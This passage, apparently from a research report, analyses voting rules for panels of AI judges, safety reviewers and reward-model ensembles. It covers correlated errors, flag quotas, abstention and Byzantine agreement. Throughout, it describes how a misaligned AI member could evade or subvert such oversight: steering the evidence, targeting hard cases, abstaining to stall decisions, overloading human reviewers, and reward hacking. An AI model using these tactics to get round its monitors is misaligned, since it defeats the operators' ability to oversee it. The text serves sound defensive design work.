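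A version of Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem also holds when the result is a number instead of a yes/no verdict. Young and Pfister (2024), in *On the maximal L1 influence of real-valued boolean functions*, prove that any bounded rule that turns n yes/no votes into a number gives some member an influence of at least the order of the result's variance times (ln n)/n. A member's influence here is the average distance between the result and its mean over that member's two possible votes, with the other votes held fixed.

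### Tests on panels of judges

*RoPoLL* compares these rules on panels of three judges drawn from 13 open-weight models. The judges scored answers on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the experimenters replaced some of the scores with bad ones. *RoPoLL* combines the scores with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of scores. Unlike separate medians for each attribute, it can discount a judge whose scores are individually plausible but unusual in combination.

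One test used answers that human raters had scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The experimenters replaced 30% of the judges' sets of scores with random extremes. One panel's typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The two rules' errors differed by at most 0.3 points when the bad scores were all zeros or mirror images of the right ones, but the mean's error was up to about 540 times larger than the geometric median's when the bad scores could be arbitrarily large.

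Without bad scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. If the judges' errors were independent and normally distributed, the median of three scores would have an error about 16% higher than their mean. The actual increase was smaller, probably because the judges' errors were correlated, which makes averaging less effective. The mean was slightly better when the experimenters added scores that were imprecise but not biased.

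The bad scores in these tests affected judges at random from case to case, so the tests represent scattered failures better than one persistently misaligned judge. With three judges and a 30% failure rate, at least two judges fail in about 22% of cases, which makes the median unreliable in those cases.

The choice between mean and median also matters for ordinary disagreements. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' scores and compares it with the mean across 168,383 sets of scores. On two of the most judgement-dependent measures, using the mean would have moved more than half the results by over 0.05. When a judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark removes that judge and averages the other two. This avoids favouritism, but it gives each remaining judge half the weight and removes the median's protection against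 a single outlying score.

### Reward-model ensembles

During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaging the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, makes this harder. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced reward hacking. In one of these, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed before learning to score answers. Even then, every member scored answers with certain flaws too highly.

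Some operators use a pessimistic rule instead of the mean, such as the lowest score or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all these rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

Here r is each reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. The combined score is close to the mean of the models' scores when β is large and close to the minimum when β is near zero.

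Scoring each answer pessimistically protects against a reward model that overrates a bad answer, but it can let one misaligned model block a good answer by giving it a very low score. Suppose four honest reward models give a bad answer 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and a good answer 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A fifth, misaligned model gives the bad answer 1 and the good answer 0. The good answer still wins on the mean, by 0.68 to 0.40, and on the median, by 0.8 to 0.3. But the bad answer wins under the pessimistic formula with β at 0.1, by 0.26 to 0.16, and under the minimum, by 0.2 to 0.

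The mean has its own weakness when the operator generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. In an ensemble of five, a misaligned reward model can give one answer a score of 1 and all the others 0. That answer then wins if its average score from the four honest models is within 0.25 of the highest average they give any answer. With more answers to choose from, it is more likely that one of them both serves the misaligned model's purpose and scores almost as well as the best.

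Honest errors also become more harmful under this kind of search, because the winner tends to be an answer that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that with K answers, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. Five reward models with independent errors reduce v to 20% of a single model's variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, v falls only to 60%, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained model approaches the best achievable one, but that if the reward models share a bias, training converges on what the bias favours.

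## When the honest members make the same mistakes

Voting, like averaging, cannot correct an error that every member shares. Most of the calculations so far assumed that honest members err independently, so that one member's mistake on a case makes the others no more likely to be wrong. Language models break this assumption. Developers train them on much of the same text, so they can learn the same misconceptions. The members of a panel often read the same document or search results, and an error there reaches all of them. Some cases are also harder than others, so mistakes cluster on the hard ones even if the models have nothing else in common.

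Shared mistakes generally lower a panel's accuracy, but they can either raise or lower one member's influence.

### Easy and hard cases

Suppose each of the nine reviewers is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% of the time on hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Errors are independent within each kind of case. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Cases | Accuracy, all honest | Influence of each reviewer | Accuracy, one always wrong |
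|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.9) | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Hard (p = 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.363 |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.750 | 0.139 | 0.679 |
| All alike (p = 0.7) | 0.901 | 0.136 | 0.806 |

The panel's accuracy drops from 90.1% to 75.0%, while each reviewer's average influence barely changes, from 0.136 to 0.139. The two influence figures are this close partly by chance. If the reviewers were always right on easy cases and right 40% of the time on hard ones, their average influence would be 0.116 and the panel's accuracy would be 63.3%.

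The influence is also concentrated in hard cases, which the average doesn't show. Hard cases make up 98% of those in which a given reviewer is pivotal, so a misaligned member that can choose which actions to propose will propose hard ones. If an action deserves rejection, the member's yes vote raises the chance of approval from 0.1% to 0.5% on an easy case, and from 50% to 64% on a hard one. The member may not even need its vote on cases where honest reviewers are right only 30% of the time, because nine honest reviewers approve a bad action 90% of the time on those cases.

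An always-wrong member lowers this panel's accuracy by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 9.5 when all cases are alike, because an honest reviewer in its place would get half of the hard cases wrong anyway. For the same reason, its wrong votes on hard cases are difficult to tell from honest mistakes.

Adding honest reviewers helps much less here than it did when all cases were alike, where six more reviewers made up for one that was always wrong. Now the panel can never be right more than 75% of the time, because its decision on a hard case is a coin toss no matter how many members vote. With one always-wrong member, the panel needs about 400 reviewers to come within a percentage point of that limit.

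### A report that misleads everyone

Suppose that all nine reviewers read the same report before voting, and that in 20% of cases the report misleads all of them. In the other cases they err independently and are each right 87.5% of the time, so each is again right 70% of the time overall. The panel is right 79.8% of the time, but each reviewer's influence is only 0.008. The honest reviewers are either unanimously wrong or usually right by a wide margin, so an always-wrong member lowers accuracy by 0.7 points.

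The operator of such a panel faces a greater risk from whoever writes the report its members read than from any one member, because the writer can change all nine votes at once. A misaligned model that prepares the evidence can therefore steer the decision without voting.

### The effective number of independent members

The usual summary of shared errors is the effective number of independent members. On each case, some share of the members is wrong, and this share varies more from case to case if their errors are correlated. The effective number is the size of the independent panel whose share of wrong members would vary equally. For k members whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, it is

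n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli takes this formula from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The effective number is k when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 limits any panel to the equivalent of four independent members.

The effective number does not determine accuracy or influence. In the example of easy and hard cases, the correlation is 0.19 and the nine reviewers count as 3.6 independent ones. In the example of the misleading report, the correlation is 0.58 and they count as only 1.6, but the panel is more accurate and each member has far less influence. A panel of three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time would be right 78.4% of the time, while the panel that counts as 3.6 is right 75.0% of the time. An operator who wants to know a member's influence still has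 to count how often its vote is pivotal.

On Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The average panel of five was already equivalent to 1.96, and a panel of any size with the same correlation could not exceed 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, a single dissenting vote could not have changed the result, yet they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected from independent judges.

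Kohli found no easy fix. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The one exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent members, about twice as many as the models.

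Adding more judges does little to raise the effective number. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* found that the full set of 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 by this formula on three language tasks. The paper also measures how closely the spread of the judges' votes matches the spread of human opinion. By that standard, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human answers per item, depending on the task. The effective number therefore depends on both the panel and the question, so a figure from one task may not apply to another.

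### Agreement on the wrong answer

When a question has more than two possible answers, wrong votes do less harm if they are spread across different wrong answers, because the right answer can then win without a majority. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' wrong answers are spread out in this way. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

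When two models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

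This measure has limited use for yes/no panels, because two members that are both wrong always give the same answer. It leaves out how often they are wrong on the same cases, which is all that matters for such panels. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They compared each model's ratings with a human's, and the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an eccentric rating makes every sensible model look wrong in the same direction.

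Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of overlap in one measure, called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly across the incorrect options. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46.

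Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Honest members of a panel may therefore be too lenient when they review the work of a misaligned model that was trained in a similar way, because they are likely to miss errors that they would have made themselves.

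Both papers found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Having the same developer added only 2 points. Replacing weak members with strong ones is still a good defence against a misaligned member, but it will probably help less than the calculations for independent voters predict.

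### How much of the agreement is only difficulty

Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy predicts, even if they share no particular flaw. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with this in mind. (Nikhil Garg is also an author of the paper by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which model j answers question i correctly with probability

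Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. The residual is the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, minus this probability. If two models' residuals are correlated, the models share errors that ability and difficulty do not explain. When Jo and colleagues treated all questions as equally hard, most models appeared strongly correlated. When they estimated each question's difficulty, the correlations became much weaker, and some became slightly negative.

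*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar result from the records of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median pair had a κ of 0.498, but after a similar adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between residuals was −0.018. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. In a test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

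These results do not prove that the models err independently, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by training 40 random forests, a common type of prediction program, to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 40 programs were near copies of each other, but their errors seemed almost independent until the researchers added other types of program to the analysis. OpenAI's models on Helm showed the same pattern. Jo and colleagues also proved that any pattern of joint errors can look like independent errors if the model of difficulty is complicated enough.

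Kohli avoided this problem by using human disagreement to measure difficulty. He sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 annotators disagreed, then simulated judges that erred independently within each group. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with ten groups. Even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. But human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so this method may underestimate how much of the gap difficulty explains.

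The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the same failures. A question that people find easy and nearly every model gets wrong counts as a shared error under Kohli's method and a hard question under Zinner's, but the majority gets it wrong either way. In the example of easy and hard cases, the reviewers' errors are independent once the difficulty of the case is known, and the panel still loses 15 points of accuracy.

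The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for every available model, replacing members won't help, and the operator needs better evidence or a human reviewer. If the errors come from a common training history, a model with a different history could correct them. Jo and colleagues found signs of such a history on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the models formed clusters that matched contributor and model family better than they matched any difference in subject knowledge. On Helm, whose models are less varied, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all alike.

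### Whether mixing developers helps

Many operators try to make errors less correlated by choosing models from different developers. The measured benefit ranges from modest to none. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula above, a panel from one family can count as at most 1.9 independent judges, however large it is, and a panel with every judge from a different family can count as at most 2.9. The actual panel counted as about 2.6 and was more accurate than any of its members. Some configurations differed in their prompts, so the correlation within families may partly reflect near copies of one judge.

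Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, although the panel had only two same-family pairs. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

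Other results also suggest that the developer's name is a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues predicted before their experiment that errors would be more correlated within a model family than across families. The difference reached the threshold they had set in advance on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but even there the ten judges were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. When Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed, the groups matched the developers hardly better than chance.

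An operator can do better by measuring which models make the same mistakes. A second search in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also replaced at most two of the most accurate judges, but selected for more varied errors as well as higher accuracy. The judges it removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were still 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the old ones, because the search removed strong judges whose errors overlapped.

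Mixing developers can also reduce the risk of a coalition of misaligned models, which error correlations do not measure. If one developer's training has produced a misaligned model, that developer's other models may have the same problem. An operator may therefore have good reason to limit each developer to one seat, even if the honest members' errors stay as correlated as before.

### When every member gets the same evidence

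Giving all members the same evidence can make them both more accurate and more likely to fail together. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, asked 34 models 169 multiple-choice questions about radiology. The models answered each question first from their own knowledge and then again with a report, the same for every model, that an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference source.

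The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 74% to 81%. Small models, such as Gemma-3-4B, improved the most, with Gemma-3-4B rising from 51% to 71%. The models also agreed more. On the median question, the share that chose the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%.

Agreement grew on 95 questions where the most popular answer was right, and on 11 questions, or 7%, where it was wrong. The share of questions that most models got right rose from 50% to 72%, while the share that few models got right rose slightly, from 9% to 11%. The share in between, where a panel would be most divided, fell from 41% to 17%. A misaligned member of such a panel would probably have had fewer chances to decide the result with the report than without it, but the panel would have been harder to correct on the questions where the report led it to a wrong answer.

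*When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) is a cleaner test of shared evidence because it keeps the quality of the evidence fixed and changes only whether every system sees the same version. Eight AI systems tried to repair corrupted records. In one condition all eight received the same corrupted version of a record, and in the other each received a version drawn separately from the same pool. The average failure rate was almost the same, 59.9% with the shared version and 59.2% with separate ones, but all eight systems failed together on 7.0% of records with the shared version and 4.6% with separate ones. The study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect, partly because its analysis departed from the plan, so the increase needs replication.

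If the same holds for voting panels, an operator who tested members one at a time would miss the problem. Giving members evidence from separate sources might reduce it, although Zinner found in an earlier study that changing the source of evidence reduced the overlap between the models' failures less than replacing one model with another did.

### Panels of AI peer reviewers

Reviewers of a scientific paper face the same difficulties, read the same evidence and discuss the paper with each other. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the models with the human reviewers at each stage, from the first independent reviews, through rebuttal and discussion, to the final decision.

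A single model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. The eight reviews combined also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

Letting the models read one another's reviews did not correct these errors, which persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the decision. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. An operator who saw only the final scores might have taken the agreement as a sign that discussion had settled the matter. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied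 set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores.

The reviews also affected models that had no part in writing them. In a separate experiment, nine models each decided whether to accept a paper after reading its reviews. With AI-written reviews, all nine went against the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% with human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews, and a conference's decision is not always right. But if the nine models had voted as a panel, no single member could have changed the result on the papers where all nine went against the conference.

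## Quotas, vetoes and the choice not to decide

Under simple majority, a member has as much power to block an action as to get one approved. Many operators would rather lose some time than approve something dangerous. They can raise the number of votes needed for approval, or let the panel leave close cases undecided. Either change makes it harder for a member to force a bad approval but easier to block a good action.

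### Coleman's two indices

Coleman's indices measure the two powers separately, using the same coin-flip votes as the Banzhaf index. Let w be the number of the 2ⁿ combinations of votes in which the panel acts, and h the number of those in which member i could have stopped the action by changing its yes to a no. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the formulas:

power to prevent action = h / w

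power to initiate action = h / (2ⁿ − w)

The first is the chance that the member could have stopped an action the panel took. The second is the chance that it could have brought about an action the panel did not take. The figures below are for nine members with equal votes.

| Yes votes needed | Power to prevent | Power to initiate | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
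| 6 | 0.431 | 0.147 | 0.219 |
| 7 | 0.609 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Leech shows that the Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is never more than twice the smaller one. When approval needs all nine votes, each member has an index of 0.004 and looks almost powerless, although each can block every action. The United States has this kind of veto over certain important decisions at the International Monetary Fund, but it needs other members' votes to pass them.

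Vetoes can leave a group almost unable to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the United Nations Security Council's original rules nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the council made this worse. If every member voted by coin flip, the original council of 11, with five vetoes and a quota of seven, would have passed 2.8% of proposals. The present council of 15, with five vetoes and a quota of nine, would pass 2.6%.

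A fire alarm works the other way, because any one person can raise it. In a group of nine, each person's power to initiate the alarm is 1 and the power to prevent it is 1/511. A safety panel that blocks an action on a single flag uses the same rule. Voting theorists often insist that a quota must exceed half the votes, which would exclude such rules, but Leech calls this insistence "little more than a bad habit".

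### How many flags should block an action

Suppose each of the nine reviewers flags an unsafe action with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The table shows how many actions pass under different quotas.

| Flags needed to block | Unsafe actions passed, all honest | Unsafe actions passed, one member never flags | Safe actions passed, all honest | Safe actions passed, one member always flags |
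|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.007% | 63.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 92.9% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 0.43% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 19.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If one flag is enough to block an action, almost no unsafe action passes, but honest mistakes alone block 37% of safe actions, and a single hostile member can block them all. With a quota of two flags, the hostile member can block a safe action only if at least one of the other eight members flags it by mistake. That happens for 34% of safe actions, so 66% still pass. This quota also lets through few unsafe actions, only 0.13% even when one member stays silent.

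If q flags block an action, any q members acting together can block everything, and any 10 − q members can pass anything by staying silent. Because these two numbers add up to ten, raising the quota makes it harder for a group to block everything but easier for a group to let unsafe actions through.

Shared errors change these figures. If the eight honest reviewers all flagged the same 5% of safe actions, a quota of two would pass the other 95% even with a member that flagged everything. But if they also missed the same 30% of unsafe actions, no quota above one would stop those actions unless misaligned members flagged them.

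Low flag quotas are useful when the judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on high-school students' faulty programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human-labelled examples to find that four was the best quota.

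The study also shows that it matters which votes a quota counts. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or unusable. This hardly affected the rule that counted "invalid" votes, but a rule that required ten "valid" votes treated every missing verdict as a vote to reject. Under such a rule, a misaligned judge can help block an answer by not replying, which looks like a technical fault.

### Setting the quota from the costs of the two errors

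The best quota depends on how common unsafe actions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, so there are 99 safe actions for every unsafe one. If all nine reviewers are honest, lowering the quota from three flags to two stops another 0.39% of unsafe actions but blocks another 6.3% of safe ones. The lower quota is worthwhile only if passing an unsafe action does at least 1,600 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

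A misaligned member can move this threshold in either direction. If one member never flags unsafe actions but otherwise behaves honestly, the threshold falls to about 620, because the panel has lost a flag that it needs. If one member flags every safe action, the threshold rises to about 7,200. The operator therefore has to judge whether a misaligned member is more likely to let unsafe actions through or block safe ones.

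### Six votes out of nine

With flag quotas, every action either passes or does not. The operator can instead require six of the nine votes for either result and leave the case undecided if neither side gets six. The next table shows the percentage of cases that the panel decides correctly, decides incorrectly and leaves undecided, assuming each honest member is right with probability 0.7.

| Votes needed for either result | All honest: right / wrong / undecided | One always wrong: right / wrong / undecided |
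|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1 / 9.9 / 0 | 80.6 / 19.4 / 0 |
| 6 | 73.0 / 2.5 / 24.5 | 55.2 / 5.8 / 39.0 |
| 7 | 46.3 / 0.4 / 53.3 | 25.5 / 1.1 / 73.3 |

With one always-wrong member, the panel makes wrong decisions in 5.8% of cases under the six-vote rule, compared with 19.4% under simple majority. Even an entirely honest panel makes more wrong decisions under simple majority, at 9.9%. However, under the six-vote rule, the panel with the always-wrong member decides only 61% of cases.

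Here, the bad member turns 17.8% of cases from right decisions into undecided ones, and 3.3% from undecided into wrong decisions. It never turns a right decision directly into a wrong one. Both figures come from applying the harm formula separately at each quota.

Suppose a panel of n members approves with at least q yes votes and rejects with at least r no votes. Rejection then means at most n − r yes votes. To turn an approval into a rejection, the number of yes votes must fall from at least q to at most n − r, a drop of at least q + r − n. One member can change the count by only one, so they can do this only if q + r − n is 1. If the two quotas leave a gap, meaning that some number of yes votes satisfies neither, q + r − n is at least 2. One vote can then move a case into or out of abstention, but not from approval to rejection.

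The same argument gives the size of the coalition needed to reverse a decision. With nine members, it takes one under simple majority (5 + 5 − 9 = 1), three under the six-vote rule (6 + 6 − 9 = 3) and five under a quota of seven (7 + 7 − 9 = 5).

A misaligned member that wants to prevent a decision can do so more often by not voting than by voting wrongly. If the quota stays at six, the panel leaves 43.7% of cases undecided when the member never votes, compared with 39.0% when it always votes wrongly, because neither side gets its vote. Most voting indices don't account for abstention. *Ternary Voting Games* (Machover and Felsenthal, 1997) extended the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices to rules that let each voter say yes, say no or abstain. An operator can remove the advantage of not voting by having a spare model vote whenever a member fails to.

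Forced abstention can also occur when models generate text together by the method of Kalai and colleagues.

### What agreement quotas achieve with real models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured the trade-off between accuracy and abstention with four models from different families. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the panel's most common answer was right 95.6% of the time. Answering only when all four models agreed raised accuracy to 99.5% but left 15% of the problems unanswered. Requiring three of the four to agree gave 98.5% and left 6% unanswered. One misaligned model could have blocked every answer under the unanimity rule, but under the three-of-four rule it could have blocked only those on which the other three did not all agree.

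The quotas worked less well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Requiring all four models to agree raised accuracy from 36.9% to 76.9% but left 87% of the questions unanswered. On six of the 198 questions, all four models gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four were shared mistakes, which no agreement quota can catch. In one, every model gave a chemical energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram.

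An operator can also let members report that a case has no clear answer. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges checked factual claims and could answer that the evidence conflicted. The paper examines 27 claims that the majority declared supported or refuted despite conflicting evidence. All three judges made the same mistake on 14 of them, and on the other 13 two judges outvoted one that had declined to take a side. Reporting a conflict whenever any judge did reduced the rate of these errors from 18.7% to 10.0%, but the same rule would let one misaligned judge leave every claim undecided.

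### Who handles the undecided cases

The simplest rule is to treat an undecided action as rejected. The second quota then has no practical effect, and only the six-vote requirement for approval remains. Every abstention helps a misaligned member that wants to obstruct the operators.

Another option is to let one more model decide. If this tenth model is also right 70% of the time and errs independently, the panel is right 90.1% of the time, the same as under a simple majority of nine. But the tenth model decides 24.5% of cases on its own, whereas each member of the original panel has an influence of 0.136 under simple majority. Giving one model this much power makes sense only if the operator has good reason to trust it or knows it is more accurate than the others.

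Liu tested a safer version, in which two models answer first and four models vote if those two disagree. On MATH-500, this was as accurate as using all four every time and took an average of 2.2 model calls per problem. A misaligned model in the first pair can send every problem to the larger panel, raising the number of calls to four per problem, but it can't get an answer accepted at the first stage unless the other model agrees.

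Asking a language model to weigh the members' recommendations is riskier. *DiscernBench* (2026) compares this arrangement with a plain majority vote of three specialist agents that recommend whether to cooperate with a request or escalate it. The majority vote generally led to less unnecessary escalation. In one example, the deciding model escalated a routine request because one agent raised a concern, even though the other two recommended cooperating. This effectively gave one agent a veto that the operator had not intended. However, the majority vote left a case unresolved when all three agents recommended different actions.

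Many operators will want a person to handle the undecided cases, which *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) recommends for medical questions that a panel cannot answer. The same paper cites a randomised trial in which physicians who saw wrong suggestions from a language model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy. Reviewers may therefore do better if they examine the case before seeing which way the panel leaned.

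The human reviewers also have limited time. If the panel handles 1,000 cases a day under the six-vote rule, they get 245 of them when every member is honest, 390 when one always votes wrongly and 437 when one never votes. Deliberate blocking can then do more than delay decisions, because overloaded reviewers are more likely to approve something dangerous without examining it properly, and a misaligned member might fill the queue for that reason.

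Blocking is easier for the operator to notice than forcing an approval. Honest reviewers in the earlier example flag 5% of safe actions, so a member that flags all of them stands out after a few dozen cases. A member that fails to flag one unsafe action looks like an honest reviewer, since honest reviewers miss 30% of them. If the operator can replace a blocker quickly, it makes sense to give members more power to block than to force an approval. A member that blocks only one customer's payments would be harder to identify, though.

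### When abstaining is worth its cost

When nine honest members are each right with probability p = 0.7, a five to four majority is wrong 30% of the time. Sending these cases to a reviewer who is always right is worthwhile if a wrong decision costs more than about 3.3 reviews. A six to three majority is wrong only 7% of the time, so raising the quota to seven, which sends those cases to the reviewer too, is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than about 14 reviews. If one of the nine members is always wrong, close majorities are less reliable, and the thresholds fall to 2.9 and 7.4 reviews.

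*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to legal citations. Models had to choose which of five summaries described what a court had decided in a cited case, or answer that none did. Demir had removed the correct summary from 31% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong summary on 18.4% of the questions. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed reduced this to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct summary was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

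By those figures, requiring agreement is worthwhile once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When Demir assumed it was five times as bad, combining two models was best for every pair. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person and kept wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio, which probably varies from case to case. When both models must agree, either can block any answer, so a misaligned model can cause a great deal of extra work. It can get a false citation accepted only if the other model makes the same mistake.

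### Why agreement without a central count has a one-third limit

The rules so far assume that a trusted program collects and counts one vote from each member. Some groups have no such program, and each member has to work out the result from the messages it receives. A misaligned member can then tell some members that it voted yes and others that it voted no. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine for a member that may do this or anything else.

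The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. The paper proves that, with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m traitors.

The argument starts with a commander and two lieutenants. One of the three is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. He must attack, because the commander might be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who is ordered to retreat must retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore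 make one attack and the other retreat. A larger group also can't guarantee agreement if a third or more of its members are traitors. If it could, three generals could do the same by each playing the part of a third of the group.

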